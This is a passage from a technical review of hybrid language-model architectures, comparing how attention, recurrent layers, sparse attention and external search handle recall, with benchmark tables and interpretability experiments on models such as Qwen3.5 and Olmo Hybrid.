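Merrill and colleagues highlight a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, from 70.9 for the transformer, Olmo 3, to 85.0 for the hybrid. The two models extend the context in different ways. Olmo 3 uses YaRN, which adapts RoPE to greater lengths, while the hybrid uses DroPE, which removes RoPE after most of the training. With YaRN in both models, the hybrid leads by 6.0 points, and the other 8.1 come from switching it to DroPE. The comparison doesn't include Olmo 3 with DroPE, so we can't tell how much the transformer would have gained from the same switch.

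Olmo Hybrid also has as much full attention as Olmo 3, in a quarter of its layers. In the other three quarters, Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention and Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet. The result therefore compares a window with a recurrent state when other layers can still reach the whole text. On long texts the recurrent state was more useful, even though it takes up about a fifteenth of the memory. At 4,000 tokens, where a window of 4,096 covers everything, Olmo 3 was 3 points ahead.

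The right number of attention layers also depends on what the designer measures. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), the ratio of linear to full-attention layers mainly affects recall and has little effect on language-modelling loss. Waleffe and colleagues chose 8% because it gave the lowest loss, so that share may not be best for recall.

### When one lookup depends on another

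Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid did worse on questions that draw on several documents. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 41.9 on HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs, and the transformer scored 48.2. On another multi-document test, the hybrid scored 29.1 and the transformer scored 35.5. Over nine long-text tasks, the transformer's average was only about one point higher.

They suspect that irrelevant documents disrupt the recurrent state because the question comes only at the end. Training on unrelated texts packed into one long context may have made this worse. However, the hybrid was ahead by 38.5 to 35.0 on RULER's version of HotpotQA, which draws its irrelevant paragraphs from HotpotQA itself. The hybrid was also more sensitive to wording. On a third multi-document test, small changes to the prompt moved the original hybrid's score between 10.6 and 16.2, while the transformer's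 stayed between 15.3 and 17.7.

Theory gives some reason to expect trouble with such questions. Suppose a text says in one place that Maya's notebook is in the kitchen and in another that the kitchen is on the second floor. To find the notebook's floor, a model must first look up the notebook's room and then use that result to look up the floor. One pass through an attention layer performs only one round of lookups, so longer chains need more attention layers or written intermediate steps.

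*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* proves that linear-attention layers cannot make up for missing full-attention layers on long enough chains. A hybrid with too little full attention must grow with a power of the text's length $n$, while a transformer with enough can stay small. But *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) calculates that, for a block with one full-attention layer, the theorem requires a capacity of only about $n^{1/1024}$. This is 1.01 for a text of a million tokens, so the requirement does not rule out any such hybrid in practice.

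The newer paper proves a much stronger bound of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1,000 for a million tokens, which holds for any number of recurrent layers. It also offers a remedy that needs no additional cache, in which the attention layer searches the same stored keys several times and uses each result to form the next query. With $m$ searches, a small block can follow a chain of $m$ steps, but a chain of $m+1$ steps again requires a much larger block.

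There is still little experimental evidence on how much attention is enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that hybrids with several different shares of attention all failed to reason reliably over two steps, but it gives no scores.

### A few heads

Keeping whole layers may still waste attention, because a layer contains many heads and only some of them take part in recall. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, choose heads individually. They convert an existing transformer by distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one, the teacher. Their procedure has four steps:

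1. Test the teacher on a synthetic task in which it must find the value for a given key in a list.
2. Ablate one head at a time by setting its output to zero, and record how far accuracy falls.
3. Keep the heads whose loss does the most damage, and replace all the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2.
4. Train the recurrent heads to match the outputs of the teacher's layers, then train the whole student to match the teacher's predictions.

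The most important heads either gather a key and its value into a single token, such as the line break after an entry, or search those tokens for the one that matches the question. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads in 16 layers, the 20 highest-ranked heads are spread over 11 layers, with none in the last four.

The table shows how students distilled from this model perform with different numbers of attention heads. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and SWDE is the web-page extraction test described earlier. The last column gives each student's average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense, as a share of the teacher's average.

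| Attention heads | Key–value test | SWDE | Lambada | Knowledge, share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 50.7 | 101% |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 100% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 101% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 55.0 | 102% |
| 512, after distillation | 99.4 | 75.3 | 56.0 | 103% |
| Original teacher | 99.3 | 78.6 | 60.1 | 100% |

Without attention, the student keeps its knowledge but loses most of its recall. A student with ten of the 512 attention heads (2%) recovers most of that loss. Bick and colleagues report that it reaches 95% of the teacher's average on five retrieval-heavy tasks, but one of the five is the synthetic test they used to choose the heads. Without that test the figure is about 93%, and on SWDE alone it is 90%. Some of the remaining loss comes from distillation itself, since even the student with all 512 heads scores below the teacher on SWDE. For a second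 model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a student with ten of 336 heads scored 81.0 on SWDE, compared with the teacher's 82.5.

Which heads were kept mattered at least as much as how many. When Bick and colleagues kept four complete layers, or 128 heads, the SWDE score ranged from 61.1 to 75.6 depending on which four they kept. But Waleffe and colleagues found no arrangement of layers clearly better than even spacing. This may be because they trained their models from scratch, so recall could develop wherever there was attention, whereas a distilled student inherits heads whose roles are already fixed.

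When attention handles most of the recall, the recurrent state can also be smaller. In a student with 20 attention heads, cutting the state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered the SWDE score only from 72.5 to 71.0, but it lowered the key–value test score from 99.3 to 90.0. Bick and colleagues calculate that a hybrid with 2% of the heads and the small state needs 11 MB of memory for a 4,096-token text, compared with 134 MB for the original transformer. The 95% figure comes from students with the larger state, so the models with the best recall are not the ones that use the least memory.

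All of these models had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Bick and colleagues also point out that a simple key–value test may miss heads needed for other kinds of recall, such as chains of lookups.

### No attention left

Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) removed even the last attention heads in *Attention to Mamba*. Converting a one-billion-parameter Pythia transformer directly into a Mamba model had failed, with a perplexity above 100, so they converted it to linear attention first.

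They first gave each layer of the linear-attention model a small learned function for transforming queries and keys, and trained it until the layer's outputs nearly matched the teacher's. They then initialized a Mamba-2 layer from the result. The gate, the forgetting and the short convolution had no effect at first, so the new layer began as an exact copy of the linear-attention layer. Further next-token training brought these parts into use. The procedure took 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used to train the teacher.

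The student's perplexity was 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86. The student probably had an advantage, because the test text came from OpenWebText, which was also used for distillation, whereas the teacher was trained on the Pile. On Lambada the student scored 32.7 and the teacher 42.1, the largest gap among ten benchmarks. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this gap to recall, since the missing word already occurs in about 80% of the passages. Recall can't be the only problem, because the student also scored almost 5 points lower than the teacher on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that needs little recall.

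Lambada is a mild test of recall. In Bick and colleagues' experiments, adding the first ten attention heads raised the Lambada score by 3.5 points and the SWDE score by 43.4. A student that trails by 9 points on Lambada could therefore be much further behind on document extraction, which the ten benchmarks don't cover.

In exchange, the student's state takes 32 MiB at any length, while the teacher's cache grows from 128 MiB at 1,000 tokens to 2,048 MiB at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, one GPU could generate 8.5 times as many tokens per second with the student as with the teacher. At 1,000 tokens, the teacher was faster.

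These experiments don't establish the best recall that a model without attention can reach. The distillation text gave the student little training specifically in recall, and Lindqvist and Orvieto showed how much such training can help. *Physics of Language Models* suggests as a practical standard that a linear model should retrieve as reliably as a transformer of the same size from texts about as long as its training window, for example 4,000 tokens. If linear models met that standard, there would be one less reason to keep attention in hybrids.

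### What model developers have chosen

Companies that train large models have come to different conclusions about how much attention is enough. MiniMax used a hybrid of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01, then returned to full attention in all 62 layers of its M2 model. In an explanation that LMSYS (2025) published when M2 came out, MiniMax gave both evidence about the models' abilities and engineering reasons.

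*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) says that the earlier hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning at a larger scale. This fits the difficulty with chains of lookups, but the report gives no scores for the linear-attention hybrids. The scores it does give are for hybrids of full and sliding-window attention:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
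|---|---|---|
| RULER, several keys in one question, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, naming the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation with help from the context, first direction | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| The same, opposite direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The hybrid shows no difference on the two RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens, but is clearly worse at 128,000. This is good evidence that a model performs worse when too few of its heads can reach distant text. It is weaker evidence about recurrent layers, because a sliding window drops old text completely while a recurrent state keeps a summary of it. In Olmo Hybrid, replacing sliding windows with recurrent layers improved the scores on long texts.

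The way MiniMax built these hybrids may also have hurt them. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the team tried to convert a model that had already learned to retrieve with full attention. The heads responsible for retrieval had formed early, and further training could hardly change them. Sun adds that the team could have tried to find those heads and leave them unchanged, but that finding all of them is nearly impossible. Bick and colleagues' procedure finds and preserves such heads with some success in models of about one billion parameters. It is unclear whether a single synthetic test would find enough of them in a model the size of M2, which has 230 billion.

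The engineering reasons have little to do with recall. Linear attention is more sensitive than full attention to rounding when the software stores its state with few bits. Services also reuse stored results for an opening that many prompts share, and they speed up writing by drafting several tokens and then checking them together. The software for both techniques was less mature for linear attention. Sun considers all of these problems solvable. Another reason was that weaknesses were expensive to find, since they often appeared only in large models and on demanding tests.

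Other developers have adopted hybrids. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as having three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and gives efficiency as the reason for the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with this ratio, whose developers switched the recurrent layers from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention. In their experiments, the switch improved scores on educational tasks and information extraction by 2 to 4 points, so the quality of the recurrent layers evidently still matters when a quarter of the layers use full attention.

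These releases show that the developers found hybrids good enough for their products. They are weaker evidence about recall, because a company may accept slightly worse recall to make long texts much cheaper to process. But all of these models still use some attention.

### Reading a small part of a complete record

MiniMax's next model, M3, uses sparse attention instead. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but reads only a small selection of them for each new token.

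The method divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component, the indexer, compares the current token with every earlier token, with less computation than the main attention heads use. Each block receives the score of its best-matching token. The layer then selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, and applies ordinary softmax attention to their 2,048 tokens, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

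Scoring a block by its best token helps recall, because a block of 128 tokens still gets a high score when only one of them matches the query. Averaging over the block would dilute the match.

The indexer needs its own training signal because next-token training cannot directly adjust the all-or-nothing choice of the top 16 blocks. Lai and colleagues therefore train it to predict how the main heads distribute their attention within the selected blocks. At the start of this training, the main heads still attend to the full context, so the indexer can learn which tokens matter before its choices restrict the model's attention.

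They tested the method in models with 109 billion parameters. One model used full attention for most of its training, then switched to sparse attention and was trained further on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 72.1 on RULER, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It scored higher on the RULER tasks with several needles (98.9 compared with 96.6) and slightly lower on tasks that require ranking documents or answering questions from them (32.5 compared with 34.6). Lai and colleagues still list a gap in long-context retrieval as an unsolved problem, so the nearly equal RULER averages may hide worse results on some harder cases.

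Sparse attention and recurrent layers save different resources. At a million tokens, sparse attention cut the attention computation per token by a factor of 28. But it doesn't shrink the KV cache, because a later query might select any block. The indexer also makes more comparisons as the text gets longer, though each one takes little compute.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* gives a theoretical example of where this kind of selection could fail. In the 2-Sum task, a model must find pairs of numbers with a given sum. One full-attention layer can do this with a single three-dimensional head. A single block-sparse layer must grow in proportion to the block size, because a short summary of a block can't include every number in it. This is a worst-case result for one layer, and ordinary recall is easier because the cue resembles the key.

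Other developers have adopted sparse attention. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists versions from Qwen and LongCat alongside MiniMax's. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines sparse attention with recurrent layers, which the company's page *GLM-5.3-Flash* presents mainly as a way to reduce computation. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 of sparse attention. No layer in such a design applies full attention, but the sparse layers still keep a record of the whole text.

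### Searching the text from outside

An ordinary program can also store the text outside the model. When the model needs something from the text, it writes a search query, and the program adds the matching passage to the model's input. A recurrent model then has to remember only the question and a short passage. For example, Mamba-2 fails on phone books of a few thousand tokens, but a search for the name would return a single line, which Mamba-2 can easily recall.

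This preserves the complete record and the ability to choose by content. The table compares it with the other options.

| Method | Keeps all earlier text | How it finds an item | What it reads for each new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | Compares learned queries and keys | All keys and values |
| Sliding-window attention | No, only recent tokens | The same, within the window | The window |
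| Sparse attention | Yes | Selects blocks, then compares queries and keys | All index keys, but few full keys and values |
| Recurrent state | Only as a fixed-size summary | Applies a query to the summary | The whole state |
| External search | Yes, as plain text | Runs a query that the model has written | Nothing, unless the model searches |

Wen and colleagues' success with the tree problem is the best evidence for external search in this setting. A model can also handle a chain of lookups by searching again after reading each result. For example, to find which floor Maya's notebook is on, it could search for the notebook, read that it is in the kitchen, and then search for the kitchen's floor.

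But Wen and colleagues trained tiny models for that one artificial task, so the experiment doesn't show that a general language model would search at the right moments. A search for exact words also misses passages that express the same idea in different words. Programs that search by meaning can find some of these, but they usually depend on another neural network to compare the passages.

To replace attention, external search would also have to run often. Attention looks up earlier text at every token, without the model having to write a request. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's web text, about one token in 60 was an AR hit, which would mean about 17 searches per 1,000 tokens. External search is therefore better suited to a few important facts, such as a phone number or a clause in a contract, than to the many repeated names and phrases in ordinary writing.

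## What attention and recurrent layers each do in a hybrid

Hybrids can recall well with only a few attention layers. Benchmark scores measure the whole model, so they can't show whether those layers do all the recall. To find out what each layer does, researchers change something inside a trained model while it processes a prompt.

One way to test what part of a model does is ablation, which disables that part, usually by setting its output to zero. Another is a transplant, which copies an internal activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Suppose two prompts contain the same list and differ only in the key they ask about. If copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer the first prompt's question, that activation must encode which key to look up.

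Ablation and activation transplants can give different results. Ablation can miss a part's role when other layers take over, and exaggerate it when removing the part's output disrupts later layers. A transplant shows that an activation can steer the answer, but the model might still answer correctly without the part that produced it.

Neither method shows that every model needs the part in question. A hybrid may use its attention layers rather than its recurrent layers for recall simply because the attention layers learned it first.

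### Heads that gather and heads that choose

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced recall to the two kinds of heads that they later preserved in distillation. Gather heads collect the information in a stretch of text, such as the answer option "B. Access Point", into its last token. Aggregate heads search these last tokens for the one that matches the question.

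In one experiment, researchers removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, for as long as it could still do MMLU, an exam with lettered options. With one attention head left in each of the last two remaining layers, the model scored 66%. Disabling either head cut that score to about 25%, which is what guessing would give, but left the score on knowledge tests unchanged at 39%. The same two heads mattered less in the complete model, presumably because other heads could do some of the same work. On a list of 20 key–value pairs, the complete model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

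In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the position where the model answers and left every recurrent layer intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. Disabling 60 heads cut accuracy on SWDE, the web-page extraction test, from 91.7% to 39.6%. This hybrid relies on attention to choose among the gathered items.

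The same study also shows that not every model needs to rely on attention in this way. Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, which have no attention, developed their own gather and aggregate heads. These heads were less sharply focused, and the models needed more of them. A pruned Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while a pruned Llamba kept 95% with two and a pruned Falcon-Mamba kept 86% with four.

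Attention seems to do this job better. Bick and colleagues also converted Llama to a recurrent model one layer at a time, without training the layers to work together. The result scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring a single attention head from the original raised the score to 44%, and restoring that head's whole layer raised it to 50%. Restoring most other layers helped little or made things worse.

### Disabling all the attention

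In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) make the stronger claim that recall in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. They hid a sentence about what to do in San Francisco among essays of up to 4,096 tokens and tested RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. With all attention disabled, every model scored 0%. Repeating the prompt, which helps purely recurrent models, made no difference.

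Jamba still found the sentence almost every time when the researchers kept only about 15% of its attention heads, chosen because they focused most sharply on a few tokens. With only those heads, its MMLU score fell by 6 points, compared with about 42 points with all attention disabled. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that depend less on recall, disabling all attention lowered its score by only 6.6 points.

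In a further test on RecurrentGemma-2B, blocking attention to the hidden sentence only while the model wrote its answer cut accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. Disabling attention while the model read the prompt, then restoring it for the answer, raised accuracy from 50.3% to 68.8%. This improvement is odd, and the unmodified model was weak, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The large drop still suggests that attention has to reach the sentence while the model is answering.

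In these experiments, the recurrent layers in three trained hybrids could not recall the sentence by themselves. Michalak and Abreu never disabled those layers, so the experiments don't rule out that they contribute to recall.

### Facts from the cache, language from the state

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory. They had a hybrid read a context, which filled both the KV cache and the recurrent state. They then erased one of them and had the model read and answer a question with all its layers working normally.

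In the lookup task, the context is a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. In the language task, the context is an instruction such as "Answer only in French", followed by a question in another language. The five models in the table scored at least 99% on lookup and 94% to 97% on language with both memories intact. The table gives their scores, in percent, with only one intact.

| Model | Lookup, cache only | Lookup, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only |
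|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 99 | 0 | 1 | 72 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 | 0 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 |

The split between attention and recurrent layers is sharp for lookup in every model but less sharp for style. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction fairly often with either the attention cache or the recurrent state, but it imitated a persona from the context, such as a pirate, better with the cache.

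With only the cache, a model could often report the instruction without following it. When asked which language it was supposed to use, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name 90% of the time, but it almost never answered an ordinary question in that language.

The state seems to retain the gist of a text. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B was asked whether "sleep" had been on it. With only the state, it wrongly answered yes to related words like this 87% of the time, but to unrelated words only 10%. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. With only the state, it also sometimes accepted "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", so the state kept parts of words without reliably recording which belonged together.

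Afendulev and colleagues then combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the value from the cache's dictionary in the language requested by the state's context. In Falcon-H1-34B, the value always came from the cache's dictionary, but the language matched the instruction in the state's context only 71% to 72% of the time.

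### One transplant, step by step

The evidence so far suggests that attention alone does the lookup. But an attention head needs a query to look anything up, and in a hybrid, recurrent layers process the question before the head receives it. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested whether those layers determine what the head looks up.

The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers, numbered from 0, with one attention layer after every three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. When the researchers cut the model off after layer 18, it did no better than guessing which of eight values was right. When they also kept layer 19, an attention layer, it recovered two thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing. They therefore focused on layer 19 and the three recurrent layers before it.

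The transplant works as follows:

1. Write two prompts with the same dictionary of eight pairs. The donor prompt asks for the value of "banana", and the host prompt asks for the value of "ginger". Suppose that the right answers are "yellow" and "iron".
2. Run the donor prompt and record the outputs of layers 16 to 18 at the last token, just before the answer.
3. Run the host prompt. At its last token, replace the outputs of the same layers with the recorded ones. Leave the host's dictionary, question and KV cache as they are.
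4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

After the transplant, the host gave the donor's answer, "yellow" rather than "iron" in this example, in 99% of 100 such pairs, and in 97% and 98% with two other prompt formats, so these recurrent layers play a part in choosing the item. Attention in layer 19 also moved to the donor's dictionary entry. Transplants from other groups of recurrent layers never changed the answer, and neither did transplanting the outputs of layers 16 to 18 at the dictionary's tokens.

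Zeng and colleagues next tested whether the recurrent layers affect attention's query or its keys. When they computed the query as if layers 16 to 18 were missing and kept the normal keys, attention favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts. When they instead kept the normal query and computed the keys without those layers, attention favoured the right entry every time. The recurrent layers therefore affect attention mainly through the query.

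The recurrent state already held the choice of item before the last token. Copying only the donor's state in these three layers, and letting the host process its own last token, also redirected 99% of answers. Replacing the layers' input at the last token with the donor's, while keeping the host's state, redirected none, so the state had evidently stored which key the question asked about.

Ablation would have given a misleading picture of these layers. Removing them left accuracy at 100% in two prompt formats and 76% in the third. The share of layer 19's attention on the correct entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. The next table shows, in percent, how much the two methods can differ across models in the same family.

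| Model | Accuracy after ablation | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34 | 75 |

In the two largest models, no single group of recurrent layers could redirect the answer, so the figures for those models are for several groups together. The smallest model needs the recurrent layers that build its query, while the 27-billion-parameter model can reach the answer in other ways. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the largest model, which activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, also depends heavily on these layers.

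Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Setting the outputs of the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B to zero cut recall to 1%, even though all the attention layers were intact. Replacing those layers with a fixed linear map that processes each token separately restored recall to 100%. For this task, the later layers needed only the tokens' identities in a usable form, not the recurrence. The linear map did worsen general text prediction, raising perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7, but zeroing the outputs raised it to 1,059, which shows that the ablation had damaged far more than recall.

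The query-building computation is similar in at least one other model family. Removing the corresponding recurrent layers from Granite4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2, reduced its accuracy to 1%. Inserting the layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in their place restored accuracy to 92%. Neither model was retrained, but linear maps were fitted to translate between their activations. A linear map alone restored accuracy to 24%. All these tests used short dictionaries with single-token answers, so it is unclear how well the results apply to recall from ordinary documents.

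### Recall after the last attention layer

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions that require two lookups. For example, the model reads a story in which the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and is asked "Where is the ball?" It has to work out the key "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, and then use it to find the garden.

The researchers transplanted activations from one story (the donor) into another (the host) that put Alice in a different place. The model should then give Alice's location in the donor story if the activation carries the finished answer, and her location in the host story if it carries only the key for looking up the answer. Across twelve transformers and hybrids, the activation behaved most like a key just before an attention layer, and that layer partly or completely converted it into an answer. In Nemotron-H,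 four attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers before the main attention layer partly changed whom the model looked up, consistent with the finding that recurrent layers prepare the query.

Several hybrids have recurrent layers after their last attention layer. Kale and colleagues tested whether these layers could still retrieve information from their own state. In the original story, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. The researchers replaced the state of the final recurrent layers with the state from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. That prompt asked about a cup belonging to Carol, who was in the hall, so the correct answer was "hall". If the final layers can look up Alice in the new state, the model should become more likely to say "kitchen".

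This happened in four of the seven hybrids tested. The new state multiplied the odds of the place it stored by 1.3 to 2.7, compared with a state from the same cup prompt without the exchange. The largest effect was in Nemotron-H, where the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" rose in all 200 stories. When the researchers exchanged two places the question was not about, the factor was only 1.06.

An effect of this size rarely changes the answer. If "garden" starts out 100 times as likely as "kitchen", reducing that ratio by a factor of 2.7 still leaves "garden" 37 times as likely. The researchers therefore also skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. Changing the state then made its version of Alice's location the top-ranked answer in an additional 22% of stories in Nemotron-H and 11% in Granite-4.0-H-Small, but in less than 5% in the other two models.

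When the stories were rearranged so that Alice's location appeared in a different row, the answer followed the name more than the row in the two models tested, as expected if the state stores values under keys. But in Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the locations were numbers. Two other hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, Nemotron-H-47B and Nano-12B-v2, showed no effect, although a smaller model distilled from Nano-12B-v2 did show it. Neither the architecture nor the pretraining data explains which models use their state this way.

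The final recurrent layers computed their state from activations that had already passed through every attention layer, and attention may have helped associate each name with a place. The result therefore doesn't show that these recurrent layers could recall without attention elsewhere in the model.

### How the findings fit together

The cache experiments and the query-building result differ because the interventions came at different times. Afendulev and colleagues erased Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent state after the dictionary but before the question, so the recurrent layers could still read the question and build a query. The model answered 89% of lookup questions. Zeng and colleagues intervened after the model had read the question. Together, the results suggest that the cache supplies the stored item while recurrent layers help specify which item to fetch.

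The 0% recall from the state is also compatible with the evidence of retrieval after the last attention layer, because the experiments measured different things. An exact-answer score stays at zero when the right answer's probability rises slightly but remains low. The factors that Kale and colleagues measured could therefore exist in a model that never gives the right answer from its state alone.

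How much attention contributes also depends on the task. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about documents, again letting information from the document reach the question through only one kind of memory. With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document and 46% when it did not. It kept 60% when the answer depended on one piece of evidence and 50% when it depended on several. Attention thus contributes most to the exact lookups that recall tests measure, and somewhat less when the model has to infer the answer or combine evidence.

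Results from one hybrid may not apply to another, as the Qwen3.5 family shows. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studied two hybrids with fewer than a billion parameters and included an ordinary transformer to check which patterns were specific to hybrids. It presents its findings as hypotheses for larger models.

A more basic worry is that these interventions put models in states that never occur in normal use. During training, the cache and the recurrent state always come from the same text. If a researcher erases one, the model may fail because the combination is unfamiliar, even if the remaining memory contains the answer. Michalak and Abreu raise a similar problem with ablation, since disabling heads in one layer distorts the input to every later layer.

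Combining a cache and a state from two real contexts reduces this worry, because both memories are intact. The sharp split in Qwen3.5-4B still appeared in that test, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain it. But the cache and the state then contain different values for the same key, and the model could output the cache's value even if the state's value wasn't missing. Kale and colleagues also avoid zeroing, by always inserting an activation that the same model produced on a closely matched prompt. Even so, a transplant can combine activations that would not normally occur together.

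Software can also cause a false zero in a test of the recurrent state. Much public software for hybrids uses a restored state only when the next input is a single token. If the question arrives as several tokens at once, the software ignores the state and starts from scratch without an error message, so the test measures a model that has seen no context. Afendulev and colleagues caught this in one model by checking whether restoring the state changed its output at all, and fixed it by feeding in the question one token at a time.

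### Changing the division of labour

Lee and colleagues tested whether this division of work depends on how the hybrid is trained. Before further training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.2% on six sets of questions about documents. It scored 20.2% when information from the document could pass only through attention, and 5.1% when it could pass only through the recurrent state.

They then trained the model on question answering in two ways, using the same total computation for each. In the modified version, they also trained it on each answer with attention to the document blocked, so that it had to use the state.

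| Training | Both memories | Attention only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary question answering | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| With practice using only the state | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |

The new objective more than quadrupled the score from the state alone without enlarging the state, so much of the earlier reliance on attention was learned. Overall accuracy also improved, mainly on long documents, but fell slightly on DROP, which has short passages.

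This still doesn't show that recurrent layers can replace attention for exact recall. Only about a third of the test questions had answers that appeared word for word in the document, so the model may have become better at using the gist of a document. The scores don't measure how well it would look up an entry in a dictionary or phone book.

### What attention cannot do alone

Keeping every token available isn't enough for state tracking, such as following a long series of swaps between variables. This limit on transformers rests on the conjecture that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. Roughly, circuits with a fixed number of steps can solve the problems in TC⁰, while problems in NC¹ may need a number of steps that grows slowly with the input's length.

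Some recurrent layers can apply swaps directly. In Gated DeltaNet, ignoring the forget gate, each token multiplies the old state by $I - \beta k k^\top$ before writing to it. Let the state contain two numbers, 3 and 5, and let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then:

$$\beta = 1:\ (3, 5) \to (4, 4), \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ (3, 5) \to (5, 3)$$

The layer swaps the numbers when $\beta = 2$, but when $\beta = 1$ it averages them, so they can no longer be told apart. Olmo Hybrid allows values of $\beta$ up to 2, an extension called negative eigenvalues, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear don't. Mamba also can't track arbitrary swaps, under the same conjecture as for transformers. Adding a recurrent layer to attention therefore doesn't always provide this ability.

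Merrill and colleagues combine state tracking with recall in a task called state-based recall. The model reads a program containing a long list of zeros and ones and five variables that point to positions in the list. After many lines that swap the variables, the model has to give the list entry that the first variable now points to. It could work out the final position and then look up the entry, or look up the entries for all five variables first and then apply the swaps to them.

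A hybrid can provably do the task with its recurrent layers either before or after attention. Assuming the conjecture, a fixed-depth transformer can't do it at every length because it can't track the swaps. A recurrent model can't either, because its state cannot hold an arbitrarily long list.

Small trained models showed the same pattern. The hybrid remained almost perfect on state-based recall at every length tested, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid fell to 57% with 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%. On plain recall from a list of 128 bits, the recurrent model scored 68%. That list would fit in eight 16-bit numbers, so the theorem about limited memory cannot explain this failure.

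The advantage extends beyond this one task. Merrill and colleagues prove that if enough blank tokens follow the input, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, such as deciding whether a long nested formula of "and" and "or" is true. Transformers with the same blank tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. It is unknown whether switching between attention and recurrence several times makes a hybrid more powerful than switching once.

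Another way around a transformer's limits is to let it write intermediate steps. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, asks how many steps each architecture needs for a task that combines recall with parity. The model reads $n$ bits, $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, and then a position $j$, and must output

$$Y_j \oplus (Y_1 \oplus Y_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus Y_n)$$

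where $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The part in brackets is 1 if the number of ones is odd. For the bits 1011 and position 2, the requested bit is 0 and the bracket is 1, so the answer is 1.

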